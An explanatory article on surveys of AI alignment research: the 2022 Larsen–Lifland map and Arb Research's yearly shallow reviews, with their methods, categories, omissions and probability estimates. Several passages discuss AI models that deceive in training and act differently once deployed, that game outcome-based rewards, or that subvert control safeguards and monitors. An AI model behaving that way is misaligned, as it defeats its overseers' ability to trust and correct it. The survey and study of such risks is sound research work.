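# Surveys that list and rate every AI alignment research agenda

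## What these surveys are and the terms they use

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on keeping that true as the systems become more capable. The field has no agreed method, and research groups work on different parts of the problem and disagree about which parts matter. Since 2022, a few small teams have tried to list all of this work, stating for each line of research who does it, how it could make advanced AI safer, and how critics have objected to it.

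In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published the earliest of the four main surveys, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* ("the 2022 map" below). It covers 24 organizations, people and approaches and gives an opinion on each. The other three are yearly "shallow reviews" by Gavin Leech, of the research consultancy Arb Research, and a changing group of co-authors, published in November 2023, December 2024 and December 2025. The latest is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The reviewers call their work "shallow" because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spend an hour or two on each entry. No 2026 edition had appeared by 6 December 2026.

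People use the word "alignment" for several different problems. The second yearly edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), cites Grietzer and Jha's list of six meanings: avoiding a takeover by AI agents, keeping an AI's reasoning intelligible to people, getting an AI to solve a problem as specified, protecting human agency, having an AI learn what humans value, and getting good long-term outcomes for society. Someone can make progress on the third without making any on the first. Leech at first wanted to list only alignment work, but colleagues pointed out that this would exclude most of what people in the field do, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The yearly reviews therefore use the wider term "AI safety", which Arb Research define as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. This includes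 "control", which means getting useful work out of an AI even if it is not aligned and may be trying to subvert its safeguards.

### Why superhuman AI is the hard test

Most alignment methods in use today depend on somebody judging what an AI produces. Developers usually start by training a large language model on a large amount of text. People, or other AI systems standing in for them, then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. If the model writes a program that no rater can follow, the ratings measure how good the program looks. A program with a well-hidden flaw can then be rated as highly as a sound one, and training pushes the model toward programs that look good.

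The 2022 map describes a cleaner version of the difficulty, which the Alignment Research Center, a small research group, was trying to solve under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". One AI, the predictor, forecasts what will happen in the world and acts on its forecasts. The aim is to build a second model, the reporter, that tells people what the predictor internally represents as true. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that humans have already answered. But a reporter can do well on those questions by stating whatever a human would think is true, and a human is simpler to model than the predictor. Such a reporter gives the same answers as an accurate one on every question people can check, and differs only on the questions they can't check, where they would need the accurate one.

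In these surveys, scalability means whether a method would still work on AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The yearly reviews use a list of "orthodox alignment problems", adapted from the alignment researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), and several items on it are versions of this question. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 26 agendas that could help with the problem that a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors, and 13 that could help with the problem that it can hack supervising software. It lists none for a third problem, that the plans needed to get through the transition safely may be too complex for people to verify. The zero is weak evidence of how much researchers care about that problem, because the 2024 review had already largely excluded it.

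The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge was too long for a person to read, at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Nobody had to read the first version to confirm that it was correct, because Lean checks every step. No program can do the same for most of what people would want from a very capable AI, such as policy advice or a plan for aligning the next AI.

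This is also why a researcher can be pleased with today's models and still expect trouble from later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. A good result on a current model is therefore limited evidence about future ones. Any verdict on whether an agenda will scale is partly a forecast, and the surveys had to either make such forecasts with very little direct evidence or avoid them.

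### Agendas and their theories of change

The shallow reviews list research agendas. An agenda is a line of research with shared aims or methods, often spread over several teams, and its boundaries are unclear. Arb Research call the relation between agendas, papers and organizations messy and many-to-many, and they allow that an agenda may be held together sociologically, by its leaders and their collaborators. Their example of a coherent agenda is Anthropic's "circuits" work, which traces small computations inside a neural network. They put the ordinary training work of the AI companies at the other extreme, since it has no leader and the people doing it hardly think of it as an agenda.

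The 2022 map mostly lists organizations and people rather than agendas. Its single row for Anthropic covers work on making language models helpful and harmless and on interpreting their internals, and the text adds a third strand, on how performance grows with model size. The number of entries in the map therefore can't be compared with the number of agendas in a later review.

Each agenda is supposed to come with a theory of change, the chain of steps by which its work would make advanced AI safer. In the case of "unlearning", a model may pick up dangerous knowledge in training, for instance about viruses, hacking or the safety controls placed on it. Developers could then erase that knowledge, which costs much less than retraining from scratch, and the model could do less harm. This works only if the knowledge is really gone, and the 2025 review's listed critique of this agenda is a paper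 arguing that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive.

Five types of agenda recur in these surveys. One is iterative alignment, which means training models on feedback about their outputs and correcting faults as they appear. AI companies do this by default, and Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a rough measure of headcount) were working on it. The reviewers coined the name to replace the common term, "prosaic alignment". They dropped that term in the 2024 review because they thought a label should be one that the people it describes would accept.

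The weak point of that method is the human judge, and scalable oversight tries to fix this by giving the judge help from AI. One form of scalable oversight is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, so that the person can reach the right verdict on a question too hard to settle alone.

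Other agendas look at how a model arrived at its output. Many language models write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text for signs of misbehavior. In 2022 this was called externalized reasoning oversight. It takes few resources, but it fails if the written reasoning is not the reasoning that produced the answer. Interpretability means working out what a trained model computes by breaking the network into parts and testing what each part does, so it does not rely on what the model writes.

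Agent foundations is further from current systems than any of these. It is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and abstractions are. Its proponents think nobody can reliably give a machine a goal without a clear account of what it means to have one.

### Forerunners

Larsen and Lifland name six earlier overviews. A writer called Larks produced the longest-running one, a yearly literature review and charity comparison for donors, from 2016 to 2021. Larks judged each organization's research output against its budget and looked at its financial reserves. Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview, written mainly for other alignment researchers, covered 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger assessed whether each proposal had the right training goal, whether the model would actually adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. Larsen reads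 all 11 as relying on interpretability to deal with deception. Also in 2020, Andrew Critch scored whole areas of AI research on their helpfulness for human survival, their educational value and their neglect, for students and researchers thinking of changing fields. Neel Nanda's 2021 overview sorted the field by the motivations behind the work, for newcomers who found it as confusing as Nanda had.

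These four works answer different questions. A donor wants to know which organization uses money well, and a proposal can be excellent even if the only group working on it is badly run. None of the four was meant to be a complete, regularly updated list of active agendas.

### The four surveys side by side

| Survey | Date | Authors | Time spent | Size | Stated purpose | Opinions on agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
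| 2022 map | August 2022 | Thomas Larsen (about 85% of the text), Eli Lifland (about 15%) | About 75 hours in all | 24 rows | Explain who is doing what in technical alignment, and why | Yes, at least one on each approach |
| 2023 review | November 2023 | Gavin Leech and a co-author posting as "Stag" | No figure | About 200 links | Index the active agendas; record what people had abandoned or renamed | No verdicts; links to critiques |
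| 2024 review | December 2024 | Leech, "Stag", Stephen McAleese, "jordine", David Mathers | About 1 hour per entry | About 300 links | Help people look things up; orient researchers; inform policy staff and funders | No comment on quality; links to critiques |
| 2025 review | December 2025 | Leech, Tomáš Gavenčiak, McAleese and others at Arb Research | About 2 hours per entry | About 70 agendas, 800 links | Bring out broad patterns; orient researchers; track what did not pan out | No verdicts; links to critiques |

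Larsen and Lifland's 75 hours, which also cover the supplements and editing, come to about three per row. Two hours per entry in 2025 is not much less, but the entries had grown. The one on red-teaming, which means attacking models on purpose to find their faults, lists 57 outputs, so two hours would leave about two minutes for each. That is too little time to assess a paper, but enough to see what it is about and file it in the right place, which is roughly what the 2025 survey says it offers.

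The surveys' aims changed over the years. Larsen and Lifland wrote theirs because they could find no good source on who was doing what and why. They expected to get some of it wrong and were counting on Cunningham's Law, the internet saying that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. In 2023, Leech was more concerned with preserving the field's history. The live agendas had changed completely in the five years since Leech entered the field, and there was no shared record of which ideas people had given up, or why, or which had carried on under a new name. The yearly reviews therefore keep a "graveyard", a list of agendas and teams that the reviewers believe to be inactive.

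Money was also part of the case for these surveys. Leech argued in 2023 that nobody can improve how a field spends its resources without knowing how it spends them now, but added that the review, unlike Larks's, was not mainly meant to direct donations. The 2024 review was still meant to help funders see quickly which work already had money and how much, though it reported that this was proving hard. The 2025 review no longer listed funders among its intended readers, and Arb Research had stopped collecting public funding figures, though it still named each agenda's funders. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker that appears repeatedly among them, topped up the 2024 review's budget and paid for the 2025 one.

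All three yearly reviews are far too long to read through, as their authors acknowledge. They designed the reviews to be searched, and also released the later two as spreadsheets. One commenter told the authors not to publish the 2024 review, arguing that its length misleads people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. They published it anyway, with a warning at the top that activity is not the same as progress.

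## How research agendas are found, sorted and left out

The yearly reviews avoid verdicts, but someone still has to choose which agendas to list, and the four surveys did this in very different ways. The 2025 edition was by far the most systematic. It is also the easiest to examine, because Arb Research published its code and data.

### The 2025 pipeline

The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team started by collecting links by hand. At around 300 links, with the pile growing fast, they wrote software to take over part of the work. The process then ran roughly as follows:

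1. The team gathered every paper on arXiv (the site where most machine learning papers first appear) with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers.
2. They added all posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and all posts filed under "AI" on its larger sister site, LessWrong. They also used four link lists that people in the field maintain, several conference and workshop pages, and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. This brought the total to more than 3,000 candidate links.
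3. A language model filtered out irrelevant links and provisionally assigned the rest to agendas.
4. Team members went through everything that remained, reclassified it, and added more links by hand.
5. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves to write up, splitting and merging agendas as they went. Agendas with no public output that year went to the end of the document, in most cases after the team had asked the people involved whether they had missed something.
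6. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft, which ran to about 80 pages, and then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick look at the parts they knew best.

The full manual pass was apparently not in the original plan. The automated sorting left systematic gaps, which Arb Research link to "LLM laziness", the tendency of language models to do only part of a long, dull task. They know of no proper study of it, though heavy users of these tools recognize it. The manual pass covered only links that the model had accepted, so a paper it wrongly rejected could come back only if a team member happened to know about it. The team set the filter conservatively, so it should have rejected little of value, but they give no error rate.

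People stayed in charge of the categories. The team tried having an AI revise the previous year's taxonomy to fit the new papers, and tried automated clustering, but liked neither result. They gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the output closely, but at least one entry was still published with invented titles for real papers.

The post is inconsistent about how many links the review includes. One passage gives about 700, from a raw scrape of over 2,000, and another gives about 800. The published data contain 3,300 candidates. The 700 and 800 figures are compatible if the team added about 100 links by hand after the scrape, but that is a guess. On any of these figures, the team rejected most of what it found.

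The search also favoured some communities. A post on the Alignment Forum became a candidate automatically. A university paper had to contain one of three phrases, have one of the 120 researchers among its authors, or be noticed by someone who keeps a link list or runs a relevant workshop. One of the phrases is "steerability", which some academics use where others would say "alignment". But a paper on how robots learn what their users want could easily contain none of the three, and Arb Research give no rule for choosing the 120 researchers.

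Expert review mostly helps correct existing entries and does little to catch missing agendas. The post thanks 34 people by name, and several of them run agendas on the list, such as Vanessa Kosoy (a mathematical theory of agents), Steven Byrnes (safety for AI that works like a brain) and John Wentworth (a theory of how concepts form). They can tell at once if the description of their own work is wrong, but they are much less likely to notice that a group is missing if none of them has heard of it.

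### What the earlier reviewers had heard of

Larsen and Lifland compiled the 2022 map from what they already knew or could learn by talking to people, without a systematic search. Larsen wrote most of it during a summer training program for alignment researchers, with Wentworth as mentor, and credits conversations with Wentworth, the other participants and many others. Larsen and Lifland warn that the length of each summary reflects how much they knew about the approach, not how good it is. They also say they included only a few academics because they were not very familiar with academic alignment work.

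This method can find small agendas that a keyword search would probably miss. One row of the map, externalized reasoning oversight, described roughly one person's summer project. By 2025, under the name chain-of-thought monitoring, it had funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But what such a map includes depends on who its authors know. This one has a row for Wentworth's own line of work, which had about two people on it, but leaves out most academic alignment research.

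*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the first yearly edition, included an agenda if Gavin Leech had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. Leech joked that not going to parties had probably left the list a couple of months out of date, but under a rule like this an agenda's chances do depend on how socially close it is to the reviewer. Leech disclosed working often with the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which had two entries. This needn't mean favoritism, since almost any active project met the rule, but the projects most at risk of exclusion were those run by people Leech didn't know.

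*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas that had published nothing since. Its team then looked for new ones in arXiv papers and at machine learning conferences. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and by "karma", the site's score from readers' votes. The review states that "The inclusion criterion is vibes: whether it seems relevant to us."

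A strict rule about relevance to AI safety would need an agreed definition of AI safety, and the field doesn't have one. In practice, the problem is that nobody outside the team can tell whether an agenda was left out deliberately. Byrnes had an entry in the 2023 review but not in the first version of the 2024 one, and the team restored it after Byrnes mentioned this in a comment. Byrnes had been working on the same agenda throughout, but an outsider could easily have concluded from the first version that it had been abandoned.

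### Agendas, organizations and the tree

Of the 24 rows in the 2022 map, 17 are for organizations or teams, four are for individual academics, and three are for ideas. This helps readers deciding where to apply for a job but makes it awkward to assess a method, because a large organization works on several methods at once and several organizations work on the same one. Interpretability, for example, appears in the rows for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood Research, each time combined with something else.

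The yearly reviews list agendas instead, though not consistently at first. The 2023 edition still had entries such as "OpenAI: Superalignment" and "Redwood: control evaluations". It also had a category for labs that pursue many approaches at once, which Leech called awkward for a taxonomy based on topics. In 2025 the reviewers made the agendas, in their words, "less charisma-based and more about solution type". They put the big AI companies in a separate section at the top, which covers the companies' safety teams, funders and critics.

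The boundaries between agendas are partly negotiated. In the comments on the 2023 review, a reader pointed out that it had left out the agenda of surrounding an untrusted model with filters, monitors and weaker trusted models, so that any attempt at a takeover is likely to fail. Leech liked the idea, and the review now has an entry called "safety scaffolds". Staff at Redwood Research, which did much of this work, replied that they saw it and their "control evaluations" as parts of a single method. By 2025 the review had one entry for control and another, "safeguards", for classifiers and monitors much like those in the scaffolds entry.

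Other agendas grew from one entry to several. Ordinary training on feedback had one entry in both 2023 and 2024, then six in 2025. One of the six was for "inoculation prompting", which means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn a general habit of misbehaving. The number of agendas in an edition is therefore a poor guide to how many ideas the field has.

The reviewers arrange the agendas in a tree, and its top level has changed every year:

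| Edition | Top-level categories |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory; labs with miscellaneous efforts |
| 2024 | Understand existing models; control the thing; safety by design; make AI solve it; theory; miscellaneous |
| 2025 | Labs; black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals |

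"Control the thing" covers any attempt to affect a model's behavior predictably, including ordinary training, so it is much broader than the agenda called control. "Make AI solve it" covers using AI to supervise or align other AI, including through debate. "Multi-agent first" covers work that starts from many AIs and people interacting, and "evals" covers tests of what models can do and tend to do.

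The main change in 2025 was to drop the split between understanding and control. That split sorted research by purpose, but much of the research serves both purposes. Activation engineering, for example, changes a model's output by changing the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers use it both to test theories about what the model is computing and to steer the model. The 2023 review therefore listed it under both understanding and control, with the same papers in each place. The 2024 edition acknowledges in a footnote that a lot of interpretability work aims to intervene in models, not just understand them.

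The new split is between black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which use its internals. This split is easier to apply, but some agendas are still hard to place. One entry under black-box safety covers steering a model by manipulating its internal representations, which would ordinarily count as a white-box method. Unlearning is also under black-box safety, although its entry describes it as a mixture of both. Arb Research admit that the white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean".

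The change makes it hard to see trends by comparing editions. The 2024 editorial reported that the field was still turning from alignment toward control. Counting the entries under each heading can't show whether this continued in 2025, because the headings now measure something else.

A tree also tends to give each piece of work one place, though much of it belongs in several. The 2024 authors noticed that quite a lot of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that either their categories or the tree structure itself was wrong. The 2025 edition kept the tree but lets a paper appear in more than one place. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* from OpenAI appears in at least four places: the company's own list, and the entries on character training, emergent misalignment (where training on one narrow bad behavior makes a model behave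 badly in general) and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training).

Some works are listed under more than one agenda, which helps readers looking up a topic but inflates the totals. The Arb Research website shows the number of papers beside each agenda, such as 34 for capability evals and 5 for measures of progress toward human-level AI. The counts for the 12 evals agendas add up to 183, nearly a quarter of the roughly 800 links in the review, but this total includes some works more than once. The red-teaming list itself includes at least two works twice.

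### What doesn't make the list

The 2024 and 2025 reviewers used only public information, and both teams say this must make them wrong by some unknown amount. This matters most for the AI companies, which know far more about their own safety work than outsiders do, but it also affects small groups. Arb Research found no public technical safety output from Conjecture, Coordinal Research or Workshop Labs in 2025, so it put them and their agendas in a separate list at the end of that year's review, though it knew all three were active in other ways.

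Public work can also be left out. The 2025 review concentrates on papers and blog posts and mostly ignores tweets, code, chat servers and privately circulated documents, which are often the only places early ideas exist. The reviewers say they try to include early and unclear work but generally fail, and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. The 2024 survey's writers similarly acknowledge that listing agendas leaves out exploratory research, or anything that "doesn't have a manifesto".

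The nine agendas under theory have 65 outputs between them in the 2025 review, hardly more than the 57 for red-teaming alone. This is partly because many more people work on red-teaming, but also because a successful attack on a current model can go straight into a paper, while somebody trying to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal may have nothing to publish for years. If the hardest parts of aligning superhuman AI are still at that stage, the reviews will list the fewest outputs for them. A short entry in the theory section is therefore weak evidence that little thinking is going on.

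Readers have complained most directly about the omission of academic research. One commenter accused the 2023 review of "LessWrong bias" and pointed to 16 projects that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded under a program on safe learning systems, with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each. Leech replied that only one of the academics involved seemed to be doing anything relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commenter answered that the line between near-term safety and AGI safety is disputed, and that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a partner in the program, had helped evaluate the projects and was unlikely to have backed many irrelevant ones.

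Neither side settled this, and it may be a question of definition more than of fact. Leech had already written in the review that it made no attempt to find the considerable amount of relevant work by academics and ordinary labs who don't call it alignment. The 2024 edition included a collaboration between the NSF and Open Philanthropy, which it described as roughly classical safety engineering applied to AI, with projects on subjects such as autonomous vehicles. It also warned that academic work was still hard to find, since parts of AI safety had become mainstream and many of the people doing it no longer post on the forums. Its example was a language-processing paper that cited only the big AI companies. The 2025 arXiv search was an attempt to reach such people, though it used only three phrases.

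All three yearly reviews deliberately leave out policy work. Leech told a commenter in 2023 that governance gets attention anyway and that the post was already unmanageable without it. Leech also regretted losing what some call "technical policy", such as ways to monitor who is using large amounts of computing power. The 2024 review describes the omission as more serious than before, because people and organizations were moving into governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, had worked on alignment theory since about 2005 and had become a policy organization. A group that makes this move falls outside the reviews' scope, so a reader who follows only the lists could think it had lost interest in the problem.

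The 2025 list of exclusions is longer and includes misuse of AI, strategy, AI rights, general tests of capability, and most work on restraining what AI systems can do. The reviewers didn't apply it strictly. They included tests of whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which concern misuse, and tests of progress toward human-level generality, which are hard to tell apart from general tests of capability. Presumably these got in because safety researchers work on them, which would make the selection closer to the "vibes" of the year before than the formal scope suggests. Arb Research cautions that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

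### Why the lists got longer

The three yearly reviews contain about 200, 300 and 800 links. Arb Research explain the last jump by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have increased by 60 in 2025, about an eighth of the actual increase. Harder searching is the obvious explanation for most of the rest, given the systematic arXiv search and the doubling of time spent on each entry.

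This calculation is rough, because Arb Research doesn't specify what the 20% measures and researchers may each have published more than before. McAleese, a co-author of the last two editions, has separately analyzed the field's growth by counting organizations and full-time equivalents. Those measure growth better than links do, because one researcher can produce a dozen links in a year, and the number a review finds depends heavily on where the reviewers look.

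The complaint that the reviews' length makes people overestimate the field's progress applies more strongly to the 2025 edition than to the 2024 one. The 2024 authors warned that their list was "an exercise in quantity", which is a fair answer to a reader looking up a single agenda. The warning is less useful to a reader who sees the totals climb, especially as the authors did not name the year's best work themselves and only linked to one researcher's picks.

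A method can have a long list of papers even as it loses support. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, an interpretability method meant to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features. That is one of the longest lists in the review, but the critiques in the same entry include a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who got negative results with the method on practical tasks and made it a lower priority.

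## How the 2022 map reached its verdicts

Larsen and Lifland state outright in the 2022 map which approaches they believe in, unlike the authors in the yearly reviews. They don't set out criteria, but most of their opinions depend on the same few questions: whether the approach deals with deception and with situations unlike those in training, whether it applies to deep learning, whether it will be ready in time, and whether it would still work after a sudden jump in what AI systems can do.

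The 2022 map describes its opinions as independent impressions, meaning roughly what each author would think without deferring to anyone else, and says many could easily change. Larsen wrote most of them and knew some of the work much better than the rest. The map has no verdict on Sam Bowman's lab at New York University because Larsen didn't understand the research well enough. He liked Conjecture's plans for interpretability but had "no idea how good the actual research is".

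### Deception and unfamiliar situations

Many of the opinions rely on a distinction, common in the field in 2022, between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another that fitted the training data equally well. One of the map's examples is an experiment from David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, in which researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right corner.

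Deception is the more dangerous version of this. A capable system with its own goal might behave well in training to keep its developers from changing it, then act differently once it is in use. Larsen thought AI agents would likely be deceptive by default, and so had little enthusiasm for work that only improves the objective. Larsen thought Anthropic's work on making language models helpful and harmless might make current models less obviously misaligned but wouldn't help align AGI. Larsen credited Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley for studying what he saw as the central difficulty, how models fail when their inputs change.

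OpenAI's plan did badly on this question. The company wanted to combine training on human feedback with scalable oversight, then have the resulting AI do alignment research. Larsen objected that almost all of this concerned outer alignment and that it was unclear how OpenAI would deal with deception. If the AI doing the research is deceptive, its results shouldn't be relied on.

Conjecture also wanted to automate alignment research, and Larsen was "very excited" about that. Larsen explained in a footnote that Conjecture planned to use models trained only to predict text, while OpenAI's would also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving things. Larsen expected reinforcement learning to produce agents with goals, and therefore with reasons to seek power.

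Redwood Research was doing adversarial training, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it not to. It practiced by trying to get a language model to continue stories without any characters getting hurt. Larsen thought adversarial training could solve alignment if the problem turned out to be pretty easy, but otherwise it might just push the misalignment into another part of the model. Even a failure rate of one in a trillion didn't reassure Larsen, because a system that gains from seeking power has an incentive to find the rare case where the training fails.

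### Whether it works with deep learning

Stuart Russell proposed what are now known as assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward. Only the person knows what the reward is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behavior. Because the machine is uncertain about the reward, it has a reason to defer to the person and accept correction.

Larsen gave deep learning about a 95% chance of scaling to AGI. In a deep learning system, nobody writes down a goal for the machine to be uncertain about. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and whatever goals the system ends up with are a side effect. Larsen thought the hard part was getting such a system to "try" to maximize the person's reward, which assistance games take for granted. Lifland put the chance that deep learning scales at more than 80%, and understood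 that Russell and others mainly expected assistance games to help if it did not. If so, Larsen's estimate leaves about a 5% chance that assistance games matter and Lifland's leaves up to 20%, even though they reached the same verdict.

The 95% covers only which kind of AI to expect. Larsen gives no number for the other half of the argument, that nobody can combine assistance games with deep learning, and the main support for it is that Larsen doesn't see how to do it. Larsen had the same problem with Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. In the company's standard example, a model learns to tell lions from huskies using photographs in which the lions are always in the desert and the huskies always in the snow, so it could be classifying by the animal or by the background. Armstrong wanted to generate every rule that fits the training data and then pick a safe one. Larsen liked the choice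 of problem but objected that someone with the right rule still wouldn't know how to make a neural network follow it.

Larsen also gave about 30% to AGI that works like a human brain, rather than AGI built with roughly today's methods. For this to be consistent with the 95%, at least 25 of the 30 percentage points must fall in futures where deep learning would also have been enough.

### Whether it will be ready in time

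Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is the clearest case of research that Larsen admired but did not expect to succeed. In standard Bayesian reasoning, an agent gives a probability to each hypothesis about the world and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is among them. An agent that is part of the world can't meet this assumption, because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. Kosoy's theory uses imprecise probabilities, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

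Kosoy's strategy is to work out what an aligned agent would look like with unlimited computing power, and then make it practical. The map compares this to chess, where people understood minimax, which searches every possible line of play, long before any machine could play well. No computer can finish that search, but understanding it helped people write programs that approximate it.

Larsen thought infra-Bayesianism directly solved the problem of the missing true hypothesis, and considered it by far the most promising direction if alignment requires a formal understanding of AI. But Larsen gave this type of theory less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time. The estimate was low mostly because it assumed a median of about ten years until AGI, and Larsen was "a lot more optimistic" given longer. Larsen similarly called Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work at MIRI "wonderful"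 but thought it was unlikely to connect with the real world before AGI arrived.

### Whether it survives a sudden jump

At the Alignment Research Center, Beth Barnes was building tests of how close a language model is to being able to seize power, regardless of whether it would try. The tests were meant to show AI companies when making a model larger was no longer safe. Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that capabilities would jump too fast for the tests to help, since a model could go from harmless to dangerous between tests. In the other 30%, the tests would help only if companies slowed down when they saw the results.

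Lifland was very excited about the same project because people had speculated a lot about how well models understood their own situation, but hardly anyone had measured it. The tests might also produce examples of attempted power-seeking that would convince other machine learning researchers. Both benefits would come before any jump in AI capabilities, so Larsen's 70% doesn't count against them.

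Larsen had a similar worry about Encultured, a start-up making an online video game as a test environment. An aligned AI should be able to play such a game with people without taking over the game's world. Larsen didn't expect this test to reveal much, because by the time an AI shows the core difficulties of alignment, it may already be powerful enough to control the real world. OpenAI's plan also depended on a slow transition, with a period when an AI is good enough to do alignment research but has not yet improved itself to superintelligence.

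Larsen's views on timing count against most theoretical work, because ten years is too short for it, and against approaches that rely on learning from failures along the way, because a sudden jump in capabilities would remove that chance. Larsen therefore favored approaches that could make progress soon and might still catch deception in a very capable system.

### Two approaches to seeing inside a model

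Eliciting latent knowledge fitted that description best. It is the attempt to build a reporter that tells people what another AI internally represents as true. Larsen described using it during training. Each training step changes a model only slightly, so any error is small at first. A working reporter would reveal the error, and the next step could correct it. Larsen rated the approach among the most promising because progress seemed possible and success would remove the problem of deception.

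But Larsen lists serious doubts. There might be no solution even in theory. Training a model against its reporter could push the model toward whatever the reporter fails to detect. If the reporter has to be smarter than the AI it reports on, there are two dangerous AIs, which might cooperate. Larsen calls plans with this weakness "godzilla strategies", presumably after sending one monster to fight another.

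Larsen was harder on Anthropic's circuits work, which already had results from real networks. Larsen thought it wouldn't scale to AGI, because models would keep growing and size is the main thing that makes them hard to interpret. An example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they got bigger would change this verdict, and few other verdicts in the map come with such a condition. Larsen still thought Anthropic's team was probably the best placed to find a new way of doing interpretability.

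Larsen seems to have judged eliciting latent knowledge and circuits by different standards. Larsen rated eliciting latent knowledge by how much a working method would help, although nobody had one and Larsen wasn't sure one could exist. The rating for circuits was instead an extrapolation from how the method worked in 2022. Applying either standard to both approaches would bring their ratings closer together.

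### Ten percent of three percent of one percent

The map contains one estimate worked out in several steps, which Lifland made for Ought, a ten-person organization where Lifland had once worked. It concerns Ought's goal of getting AI developers to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. Ought also aimed to build AI tools that help people reason, including Elicit, an assistant for researchers. Lifland was fairly optimistic about this second goal but wished Elicit focused more narrowly on alignment.

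Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) explains the difference. Suppose somebody asks an AI whether to take iron supplements. Developers who supervise outcomes train the whole system to give answers that score well, however it arrives at them. Developers who supervise the process break the task into steps that people understand, such as finding studies, checking which were randomized trials, discarding the weak ones and summarizing the rest. They give feedback on each step. Ought argued that a system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game the measure of success, and that one trained on steps has much less opportunity to do so. It conceded that the history of machine learning was evidence against its approach, since systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in both vision and language.

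Lifland objected that several things would all have to go right, and gave each an off-the-cuff probability:

- Process-based systems can compete with end-to-end training as a way to build AGI: 10%.
- If so, they are also substantially better aligned while being just as capable: 3%.
- If both of those hold, Ought either builds AGI or strongly influences whoever does: 1%.

The last two are conditional probabilities. The 3% is not the chance that process-based systems are better aligned in general, but the chance that they are in futures where they can also compete. The rule for combining such figures is

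P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

which here gives 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%. It may help to imagine 100,000 possible futures. Process-based systems are competitive in 10,000 of them. In 300 of those 10,000 they are also much better aligned, and in 3 of those 300 Ought has the necessary influence.

The 1% is meant to be the chance that Ought has much influence on the company that builds AGI in the 300 futures where the method it promoted turned out to be both competitive and much safer. AI companies would have good reason to listen to Ought in those futures, so the chance should be higher than in a typical future, where 1% sounds reasonable for a group of ten people. Lifland doesn't indicate how far the 1% already allows for this.

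Lifland converted the result into dollars using *.01% Fund* (2022), a proposal by a writer called Linch for a fund to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. It suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Lifland assumed a 50% existential risk from AI and, implicitly, that success would remove all of it. A 0.003% chance of success would then reduce the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, which is worth $15–150 million at the fund's rate. The map gives $17–167 million, apparently because Lifland rounded 0.003% to a third of 0.01%, which makes the answer a sixth of the fund's price.

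The rounding makes little difference. The three guesses make a great deal, because errors multiply along with the probabilities:

| | Competitive | Better aligned | Ought's influence | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each guess divided by 3 | 3.3% | 1% | 0.33% | 0.00011% | $0.6–6 million |
| Lifland's guesses | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% | $15–150 million |
| Each guess tripled | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.081% | $405 million–$4 billion |

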